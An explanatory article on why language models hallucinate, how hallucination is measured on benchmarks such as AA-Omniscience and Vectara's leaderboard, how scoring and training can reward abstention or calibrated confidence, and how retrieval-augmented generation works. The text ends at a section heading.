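# Managing hallucination in language models: retrieval, checking, safeguards and risk analysis

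## What hallucination is, why it happens and how it is counted

A language model is a computer program that generates text from statistical patterns in a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Their answers read fluently whether or not they are true, and occasionally a model invents a date, a court case or a book title and presents it as confidently as a real one. A plausible statement by a language model is usually called a hallucination if it is false or if the source it is supposedly based on does not support it. Instead of guessing, a model can decline to answer or write "I don't know", which is called abstention.

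A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a sampling step picks one, and the process repeats with that token added. During pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers over an enormous corpus so that the token that really came next gets a high probability. This produces a base model, which post-training turns into an assistant, mostly with example conversations and feedback. No step in the generation loop looks up facts. Any date is a well-formed continuation of "she was born on", even though only one is correct.

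### Two kinds of error

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives an example of what the literature calls an extrinsic hallucination, a false statement about the world. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open model, for the lead author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn.

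They also asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials the same model answered 2 or 3, and other companies' assistants gave answers as high as 7. The model needed no outside knowledge because the word was in the question. An answer that contradicts material in the prompt is called an intrinsic, or unfaithful, hallucination.

The distinction between faithfulness and truth matters most when a model works from a document. Suppose a company report gives last year's sales as £3 million when the true figure was £4 million. A summary that repeats the £3 million figure is faithful to the report but false, while one that gives £4 million is true but unfaithful, because the report does not support it. A model can therefore do well on a test of truth and badly on a test of faithfulness, or the reverse.

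"Hallucination" is still the usual term, but some writers object to it because in people it means a disorder of perception, and language models don't perceive anything. Some prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for filling gaps in memory with invented detail without intending to deceive. Others prefer "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard to whether it is true, because a model produces true and false sentences by the same process.

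### Why pretraining leads to errors

A common explanation for hallucination is next-word prediction itself. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, writes that the process optimises for fluency and coherence, not for accuracy. Kalai and colleagues don't think next-word prediction is the cause, since human speakers also produce one word at a time. Their argument covers any method of fitting a model to the distribution of text, whatever the model's architecture.

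They begin by assuming away the obvious culprit, which is bad data. Let every statement in the training text be true. Would a model trained on it still produce falsehoods? It need not. A program that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that recites a random training document. But both are hopeless as models of language, so the claim has to concern models that fit the training text reasonably well. Some notation helps:

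- V is the set of valid plausible strings and E the set of erroneous plausible strings; |V| and |E| are their sizes.
- p is the distribution of the training text, which puts all its weight on V.
- p̂ is the distribution of the base model.
- err is the probability that the base model generates a string from E.

Now set a different and apparently easier task, which the paper calls Is-It-Valid. Take a pile of strings, half of them drawn from the training distribution and half picked uniformly at random from the errors, and sort them into valid and invalid. Any language model can do the sorting: call a string valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and invalid otherwise. Write err_iiv for the share of strings that this procedure sorts wrongly. The paper's Corollary 1 is then

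err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the gap between how often the model generates strings above the cut-off and how often the training text contains them.

The bound comes from adding up the model's errors above and below the cut-off. Twice the sorting error equals the share of training text that falls below the cut-off plus the share of erroneous strings that land above it. Every erroneous string above the cut-off has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so if a tenth of all erroneous strings land there, the model generates one of them at least a tenth of the time. The model must also generate below-cut-off strings as often as the training text contains them, to within δ. There are only |V| valid strings, and each one below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the model generates valid strings from below the cut-off at most |V|/|E| of the time. The other strings it generates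 from below the cut-off are errors.

So generating valid text is at least as hard as telling valid from invalid text, and the error rate for generating is at least roughly twice the error rate for classifying, less two terms. The bound is strongest when those terms are small. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The term δ measures calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy (of answers given at 80% confidence, 80% are right), but only at a single cut-off, so it is a weak test. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ will be small after pretraining. If a model put too much or too little total probability on the strings above the cut-off, multiplying all their probabilities by one constant would lower the training loss, which is impossible for a model already at a minimum of the loss. They also reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, in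 which the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

When valid and invalid strings are easy to tell apart, as with spelling, the sorting error and the bound are both near zero, which fits with language models almost never misspelling words. Both are higher when the facts follow no pattern.

### Facts that appear only once

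Birthdays are the standard example of a patternless fact, because knowing a thousand of them doesn't help you predict the next. The paper gives a sharper bound for such facts, based on what it calls the singleton rate, which is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the items in a sample appeared only once, the chance that the next item will be one you haven't seen is roughly one in five.

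Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays. Many repeat Einstein's, but 20 million are the corpus's only mention of a person's birthday, perhaps in an obituary. The singleton rate is then 20%. By Turing's estimate, about one in five further birthday questions of the same sort will concern someone who is not in the data. A model that names a date for such a person will be wrong 364 times in 365. The birthdays that appear once are used to estimate how many are missing. The model will not necessarily get those birthdays wrong, since in principle it could remember them all.

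The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, here 364. With N at 100 million and δ at zero this comes to 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that an efficient, calibrated algorithm exists whose error is at most about 20.1% in this example, so the bound is nearly tight. Their own shorthand, that 20% of facts seen once means errors on at least 20%, suits very large corpora. With one million statements instead of 100 million the same formula guarantees only about 8%.

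The argument makes strong assumptions. It takes each question to have one correct answer apart from "I don't know", chosen at random and independently of all the others, with only one way to write it. Many real facts are partly guessable. For example, a surname is some evidence of a birthplace. But the argument leaves out the mistakes in real training text, which can only make hallucination worse.

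Besides lacking facts, a model can err because its design cannot capture a pattern. The "trigram" models of the 1980s and 1990s chose each word from the two before it, so they could not match "her mind" to "she" at the start of a sentence, and on a suitable pair of sentences any trigram model errs at least half the time. The miscounted Ds look like a modern example of this problem. Current models receive DEEPSEEK as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, spells the word out and correctly counts one D. Kalai and colleagues list three other sources of error: questions that no computer could feasibly answer, such as breaking a cipher; questions unlike anything in the training text; and falsehoods copied from that text.

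All of this concerns base models. Post-training could in principle remove many of these errors by teaching a model to abstain. The paper attributes the errors that remain largely to tests that give no credit for abstaining.

### The dispute over inevitability

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the much broader claim that no language model can be free of hallucination, however good its data and training. They define a formal world in which the truth is a computable function from questions to answers, and a hallucination is any mismatch between that function and the model's output. They use results from learning theory to show that no language model can learn every computable function. A model used as a general problem solver will therefore answer some questions incorrectly.

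Such proofs rely on a diagonal argument. For any model, one can define a "truth" that differs from the model's output on some question. The model is a program, so a program can compute this truth as well. Hence for every model there is some possible truth that the model gets wrong. Because this truth is defined after the model is chosen, the proof does not show how often the model errs about the actual world, or whether anyone would ever ask the question it gets wrong.

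Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, concludes from the theorem that models cannot fully correct themselves and that external aids such as document retrieval and human intervention are therefore indispensable. The advice may well be good, but it does not follow from the theorem alone, because a model with a search engine attached is still a program and the diagonal argument applies to it too.

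Kalai and colleagues answer the claim that hallucination is inevitable by describing a system that never hallucinates. It combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8. The system avoids the theorem of Xu and colleagues only because the definitions differ. Xu and colleagues count an abstention as a hallucination whenever the truth function has an answer, whereas ordinary usage does not. The system is also consistent with Corollary 1, which implies that a model that never errs must have a large δ and so cannot faithfully imitate its training text. That limitation seems acceptable, since nobody needs an assistant to reproduce the statistics of that text.

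So the theorem of Xu and colleagues rules out a program that answers every question correctly, whatever the truth may be. The construction shows that a program can avoid false statements if it may stay silent, but not that such a program would be very useful. The lookup table has almost no coverage (the share of questions a system answers), and the hard part is raising coverage without adding errors.

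In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem but deny that it explains the failures people see in practice, because the questions on which a model must fail can be vanishingly rare. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) bases the claim of inevitability on the fact that a deployed model works in an open world, where new cases can fall outside anything in its past data. This is closer to the real difficulty, but a model that recognised such cases could still abstain, and how well current models do that is an empirical question.

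### Measuring it with AA-Omniscience

The most widely quoted measurement comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version of its benchmark, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed the ambiguous or easy ones. Each question has a short, exact answer that the designers expect only a specialist to know. The models get no search engine or documents, and are told to answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than a wrong answer.

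Another language model grades each answer. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain without checking a table counts as not attempted. Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of answers with these four grades. The benchmark then reports:

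- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- index = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right one adds, so a score of zero means equal numbers of right and wrong answers. A model that abstained on all 6,000 questions would also score zero, which would have placed it fourth of 36 models in November 2025. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this flaw but reply that no real model behaved this way, and that the one that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions.

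The hallucination rate has an unusual denominator, which leaves out every question the model answered correctly. The rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect, partial and unattempted ones. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1. The results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, keeps the same formula, but the index is now called the Net Score. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new set has 3,000 questions, leaving out those that models had come to answer too easily and the 600 that had been public, and scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Most models score lower on version 1.1 simply because the easy questions have been removed.

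Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 4.2%, measured over the other 400. It gives about 17 wrong answers and, if it gives no partial ones, abstains on the remaining 383. The 17 wrong answers are also 1.7% of all questions and 2.8% of the 617 answers it gave. A user who sees only the answers will care most about the 2.8%. All three percentages describe the same behaviour, and any of them could appear in a headline as "the hallucination rate".

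*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news item on the original version, makes this kind of mistake. It defines the rate as incorrect answers over total answers, but in the same passage gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88%, which under that definition would add up to more than 100%. The figures are consistent if the rate is incorrect answers over all questions not answered correctly. Then 88% of the remaining 46% is about 40% of all questions, and 54 minus 40 is close to the model's published index of 13.

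### The scores in November 2026

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads version 1.1 with a Net Score of 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. The best score on the original version a year earlier was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Because the questions changed, the difference between the scores is not an exact measure of improvement, but the newer questions are harder, so the improvement is real and large.

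Voss gives Carbon's hallucination rate as 4.2%, but Artificial Analysis's own results page lists it as 11%. The lowest rate on that page, 4%, belongs to a different Google model, Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis's figures deserve more trust here, and Voss probably attached Argon's number to Carbon. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) made a related mistake when it presented Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate. Carbon does have the best Net Score, but that score reflects both knowledge and restraint.

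The table sets some models of 2025 beside two current ones. The values marked ≈ follow from the published ones by the formulas above.

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Index or Net Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | ≈49% | 81% | ≈−10 | Jackson and colleagues |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | ≈31% | ≈49% | 4.8 | Jackson and colleagues |
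| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | ≈22% | 26% | ≈−6 | Jackson and colleagues |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1.1 | ≈59% | ≈5% | 11% | 54 | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1.1 | 68% | ≈22% | ≈69% | 46 | Artificial Analysis |

Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on version 1.1, but it also gives nearly five times as many wrong answers as Carbon. Excluding partial answers, about 7% of Carbon's assertions are wrong, compared with 24% of Fable's. Someone who can easily check every answer might reasonably prefer Fable. Carbon is the better choice for anyone else, even though it abstains on or only partly answers more than a third of the questions. However, the label on Fable's entry includes a "fallback", which means that another model answers some of the questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) put that share at 9% for the earlier Fable 5.

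A model's index can also improve while its hallucination rate gets worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on the index than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. It answered more often when uncertain, and was also right more often. Artificial Analysis at one point listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest hallucination rate on the original version, 1%. A model can reach such a low rate by abstaining on nearly everything it does not know, even if it answers very few questions correctly. In a less extreme case, Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lower rates of 2025 but still gave more wrong answers than right ones.

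Carbon's lead may not last long. The three leaders above do not include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which were both in use by late November 2026 (thezvi, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

### Why a summarisation test gives different numbers

Vectara, a company that sells search software for businesses, runs a leaderboard that tests how faithfully models summarize documents. A program checks each summary for claims that the document does not support, and a model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that fail this check. The result depends little on the model's knowledge of the world, because the document contains the information the summary needs.

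Voss lists July 2026 rates of 7% for GPT-5.4, 5% for an unspecified Mistral model and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In October 2025, the two best models had rates of 0.6% and 0.7%, according to The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate*. These figures are second-hand. Even if they are accurate, they do not show that models got worse at summarising over those nine months. Vectara has moved to a new set of documents, as CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026) notes, so the earlier and later rates are not comparable.

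Gemini 2.5 Flash has been through both kinds of test. Its hallucination rate on summaries was 3.3%, less than half that of GPT-5.4, a newer model. Yet Jackson and colleagues single out its September 2025 version as an example of high knowledge with low reliability, because it was among the ten most accurate models on AA-Omniscience but its wrong guesses made its factual answers untrustworthy. These results are compatible because staying faithful to a source text and recognising gaps in one's own knowledge are different abilities.

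Carbon's 11% on AA-Omniscience and GPT-5.4's 7% on Vectara's test therefore don't show that Carbon hallucinates more. Vectara's figure is a percentage of all summaries, including good ones, while the AA-Omniscience figure leaves out correct answers. Carbon's figure is about 5% when converted to a share of all questions, but the two results still aren't comparable, because answering specialist questions from memory is much harder than summarizing and a model can decline those questions without penalty. A law firm that wants summaries of its own files should look at a test like Vectara's. Someone who plans to ask a chatbot about case law without a search tool will learn more from AA-Omniscience, especially its results for law.

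## Training and scoring models so that they admit ignorance

Post-training can teach a model to abstain, but most of the tests developers use to compare models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know".

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns none. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. A random guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a model that guesses on 3,650 such questions can expect about ten points, while a model that admits ignorance on all of them gets none. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. If two models have the same knowledge,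 the one that guesses whenever it is unsure will get the higher score.

Scores affect models indirectly. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the argument published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that developers choose training data, methods and final versions with such scores in mind.

### Charging for wrong answers

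Their repair is to deduct points for errors. Choose a threshold t, the confidence below which the model ought to abstain. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. So answering pays only if p is greater than t.

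For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. If a model is 60% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. If it is 80% sure, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5 and 9 at t = 0.9. The 2025 paper mistakenly prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75. A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving t points for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer.

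Exams have long deducted marks for wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues cite India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT among their examples. They propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric, and doing this in existing popular tests of language models. How confident a model should be before it answers depends on the use, since a wrong guess at what an acronym stands for does much less harm than a wrong guess at the load limit of a lift. If the penalty is stated, a single model can adjust its answers and score best whatever the penalty is. Otherwise, a model that guesses readily will score best under some penalties, and one that abstains more often will score best under others.

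### OpenAI's comparison on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. OpenAI published results on it for two of its small models, o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. Kalai and colleagues later reran both models, once with the questions alone and once with a note that wrong answers carried no penalty.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
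|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 figures | GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| OpenAI's 2025 figures | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| Rerun, plain questions | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Rerun, plain questions | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Rerun, "no penalty" stated | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Rerun, "no penalty" stated | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In OpenAI's figures, o4-mini was right on 24% of questions and GPT-5-mini on 22%, so a leaderboard that lists only accuracy would rank o4-mini first. Yet o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. When it answered, it was right about a quarter of the time, against 46% for GPT-5-mini. If each wrong answer lost one point, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −4. That puts the two models in the right order, although even GPT-5-mini would have done slightly better by abstaining on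 every question, which would score 0.

The rerun shows how much willingness to guess can raise an accuracy score. When told that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and overtook o4-mini in accuracy. Its rate of right answers rose by 5.8 points and its rate of wrong answers by 55.9. So, roughly, fewer than one in ten of its guesses on questions it would otherwise have skipped were right, which means most of its abstentions had been sensible.

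Kalai and colleagues also examined whether open rubrics would make a simple safeguard worth adopting. A model answers each question twice and abstains if it finds that the answers disagree. They tested this in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which have since had successors. The safeguard lowered every model's score on plain accuracy, with Gemini's falling from 0.71 to 0.61. When the rubric stated a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the safeguard raised every model's score, with Gemini's rising from 0.46 to 0.55.

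Most of that reversal comes from the penalty, since the safeguard also helped all four models when the graders deducted points without telling the models. Stating the penalty also helped. Without the safeguard, Grok 4 scored 0.02 under a hidden penalty of 1 and 0.22 when the prompt mentioned it. At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero despite the warning, so they would have done better by never answering. Telling a model about the penalty is of limited use if the model overrates its own answers, a problem that training is meant to address.

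### Rewarding abstention in training

In reinforcement learning, a model answers practice questions, a grader assigns each answer a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. If only correct answers earn a reward, the model learns to guess, for the reason given above.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a model +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the t/(1−t) rule with t = 0.5. Its training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to the same question and reinforces those that beat the group's average. When a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer, the paper's two-reward baseline gives both −1, so neither beats the average and the model learns nothing from that group. With three rewards, the average is −0.5, so the abstention beats it and is reinforced.

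More generally, an abstention scores above the group's average exactly when the group has more wrong answers than right ones. The group's answers therefore give a rough estimate of the model's chance of being right, so nobody has to label in advance which questions the model can answer.

The best-known result concerns Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, on a question set called CRAG, with retrieved documents in the prompt. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% of all questions, right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, and abstentions rose from about 8% to 24%. These changes are measured from the model before any of this training. The same training with two rewards, and no separate one for abstention, produced 60.3% right answers and 39.5% wrong. Adding the abstention reward therefore reduced right answers by about 4 percentage points and wrong answers by 20, which is still a very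 good trade for most purposes.

A comparison with an older method, R-Tuning, suggests that TruthRL did more than make the model abstain more often. For R-Tuning, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and trained the model to reply "I don't know" if none was right. On average across four question sets without documents, the R-Tuning and TruthRL versions of Llama abstained about equally often, on 47% and 49% of questions, but the TruthRL version was much better at choosing when to abstain. It got 31% right and 20.5% wrong, against 20% right and 33.5% wrong for R-Tuning.

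These are small models, and large ones may respond differently. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the size of the abstention reward shifted the balance between accuracy and fewer errors. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in the larger models tested. A small model does have one advantage, which Kalai and colleagues illustrate with Māori. A model that knows no Māori can decline a question in that language, whereas one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

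### When a model abstains too often

Training of this kind can make a model abstain too often. On MuSiQue, a set of hard multi-step questions, TruthRL cut the wrong answers of another small model, Qwen2.5 7B, from 76.7% to 5.3% when the model had no documents to work from. Its right answers also fell, from 7.9% to 3.6%, and it abstained on 91% of the questions. Given how little the model knew, this may well be the correct behaviour, but customers would not pay for a service that abstained so often.

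A test of abstention needs both questions that the model should answer and questions that it should decline. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a rate for each. The abstention rate is the share of questions the model should decline that it does decline, and the over-abstention rate is the share of answerable questions that it declines. A model that always replies "I don't know" scores 100% on both, which is the best possible abstention rate but the worst possible over-abstention rate.

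Even an instruction in the prompt can make a model abstain too often. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), GPT-4o was told to abstain when the evidence was inadequate. It declined every question it should have, but also 10% of the answerable ones. The main test had only 50 items, so that 10% is a handful of questions, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the size of the effect in current models could be quite different.

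Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that a model that withholds answers to avoid errors will unavoidably withhold some right ones. Their argument depends on the difference between calibration and discrimination, the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and attaches 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to withhold.

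The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Yona and colleagues find that published values for factual questions are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulate a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. Raising the model's confidence threshold until only 5% of the answers it gives are wrong also makes it withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28%, and the share falls below 5% only when AUROC reaches about 0.95.

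The 52% comes from simulated confidence scores, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure any actual product. Gemini 4 Carbon's high accuracy and few wrong answers on AA-Omniscience suggest that the trade-off may have eased since, although its results there don't show how many right answers it withholds by abstaining. The simulation does show that making a model abstain more lowers its error rate, so a claim to have reduced hallucination means little unless the model also gives more right answers than before at the same error rate. Yona and colleagues also recommend testing for damage elsewhere, since a model tuned to decline obscure questions often becomes evasive about well-known facts or less helpful with code.

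### Training a model to state its confidence

Another approach is to have the model always answer and attach a number. The user, or the software around the model, can then decide which answers to accept. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), a group at MIT trains a model to finish its reasoning with an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let a be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

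a − (q − a)²

where the squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty in weather forecasting. A right answer at full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer at full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0.

If the answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)², which is highest when q equals p. With p = 0.6, the average reward is 0.36 if the model states 60% and 0.20 if it states 100%. An honest model's average reward is p², which grows with p, so the model should still choose the answer most likely to be right rather than give a certainly wrong answer with zero confidence to avoid the penalty.

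Some penalties can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than a real attempt. Under the logarithmic score, another common choice, an answer with an even chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from many of the questions, so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten bands of confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. Calibration error was 0.37 with ordinary training for correctness and 0.03 with the new reward. Accuracy hardly changed, at 63.0% with ordinary training and 62.1% with the new reward.

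On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.21. This is much lower than the 0.46 of ordinary training, but the stated confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average. Discrimination improved less than calibration did. The AUROC on HotpotQA rose from 0.50, no better than chance, to 0.69, slightly below the value in the simulation described above. Someone who used the stated confidence to withhold doubtful answers would still lose many correct ones.

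### Hedging instead of staying silent

Yona and colleagues argue that if a model can't reliably separate its right answers from its wrong ones, it can at least mark the ones it is unsure of. Their goal, which they call faithful uncertainty, is for the doubt a model expresses to match its internal doubt. They define internal doubt by how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. Suppose a model gives 3 July as a person's birthday in six of ten attempts and other dates in the rest. A faithful reply would be something like "possibly 3 July, but I'm not sure".

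This goal is attractive because a developer can test for it without knowing the correct answers, by comparing the model's wording with its repeated answers to the same question. For the same reason, it doesn't guard against consistent errors. If the model gives the same wrong date ten times out of ten, faithful uncertainty requires it to state that date with confidence. Yona and colleagues accept this and call such cases "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix.

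They also propose to redefine hallucination as a confident error, so that a suitably hedged false statement would no longer count. The hedge is valuable, but the statement is still false. The same answers would have a lower hallucination rate under this definition than under the usual one, so the two rates are not comparable.

The proposal comes from a position paper that trains no model, so it reports no measured gain. The paper cites earlier work by Yona and others in which leading models sounded decisive even when their repeated answers varied, and some promising results from prompting and fine-tuning. It acknowledges that training examples are fixed while a model's knowledge changes, so an example that teaches "I'm not sure" about a fact the model has since learned will teach false doubt. It also notes that a model might learn a superficial habit, such as hedging whenever a name is rare,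 that has no connection to its internal state.

Yona and colleagues argue that a model can confine a hedge to a single date or line of code, in reply to the objection that people prefer decisive answers. Kalai and colleagues raise the harder problem that some users disregard warnings of low confidence. It may be better to withhold the answer from those users.

### Whether the leaderboards have changed

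Kalai and colleagues think better training methods will spread slowly as long as the main leaderboards reward guessing. In June 2025 they examined ten tests from four sources: Stanford's HELM Capabilities, the Open LLM Leaderboard, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Nine of the ten gave no credit for declining to answer. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. But "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points there as an unhelpful reply, while a fair reply containing hallucinations could earn 5 or 6.

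Humanity's Last Exam publishes a calibration error beside its accuracy score. Calibration error is useful, but it doesn't measure hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly and gave each answer a confidence of 0% would have a calibration error of zero.

The 2026 article repeats this review and does not report that any of the four has begun to penalise errors. The only change it mentions is that the Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025. Elsewhere, AA-Omniscience deducts a point for each wrong answer, and Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical report accompanying the model, uses a "net score" with the same rule. Both correspond to a confidence threshold of 50%, which is too low for questions such as the dose of a drug. Both are also separate hallucination tests, which Kalai and colleagues think have little effect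 against hundreds of tests that reward guessing.

Leaderboards create an incentive to guess, but it is hard to say how strongly developers respond to it. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which abstained on half of SimpleQA, even though it was less accurate there than its predecessor. Yona and colleagues suggest that there is also a commercial motive, because companies are often unwilling to lose the correct answers that a more cautious model would withhold. New scoring rules would not remove that motive. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question, so a model could abstain skilfully in a test with an open rubric and still guess in ordinary conversation.

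## Retrieval: giving the model documents to answer from

When a model abstains instead of giving a false answer, the user still needs the true one. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents or the open web and puts what it finds into the prompt before the model answers. RAG suits the facts that pretraining handles worst. For example, a birthday that appears once in an enormous training corpus is hard for a model to learn but may be easy to look up.

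### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose an employee asks a company's chatbot, "I've been here three years. How much notice do I have to give?" The answer, three months, is in a table in the 2026 edition of the staff handbook.

Before anyone asks a question, software splits the handbook and the company's other documents into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. The whole collection is usually too large for a prompt, and a short passage is easier to match to a question than a 90-page file. The passages often overlap a little so that a sentence at a boundary keeps some of its context. A well-designed system also stores the source's title, section and date with each passage.

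An embedding model then converts every passage into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When the question arrives, the system converts it in the same way and compares it with each passage, typically by cosine similarity:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the vector of the question, d is the vector of a passage, and |q| and |d| are their lengths. The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. This kind of search can match a question about "notice" to a passage about resigning that never uses the word. It is less dependable for exact strings such as form numbers and surnames, so many systems also run a keyword search and merge the results.

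A user's own words often make a poor search query. If the employee then asks "and for managers?", those three words match too much of the handbook to be useful. A language model therefore rewrites the follow-up as a full query, such as "notice period for managers who resign after three years".

Comparing vectors is fast but rough, and might produce 50 candidates. A slower model called a reranker takes the question together with each candidate and scores how well the passage answers it. The system keeps the best five or so and pastes them into the prompt, each with a label. It then adds the question and tells the model to answer only from these passages, put the source's label after each sentence, and say so if the answer isn't there.

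The model then generates its answer token by token, as usual, and nothing forces it to copy from the passages. It also generates the citation label after a sentence, so the label can be wrong about where the sentence came from.

A chatbot with web search works in much the same way. A search engine supplies the index, and the model writes the queries, opens some of the results and may search again before it answers.

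### Where each step can fail

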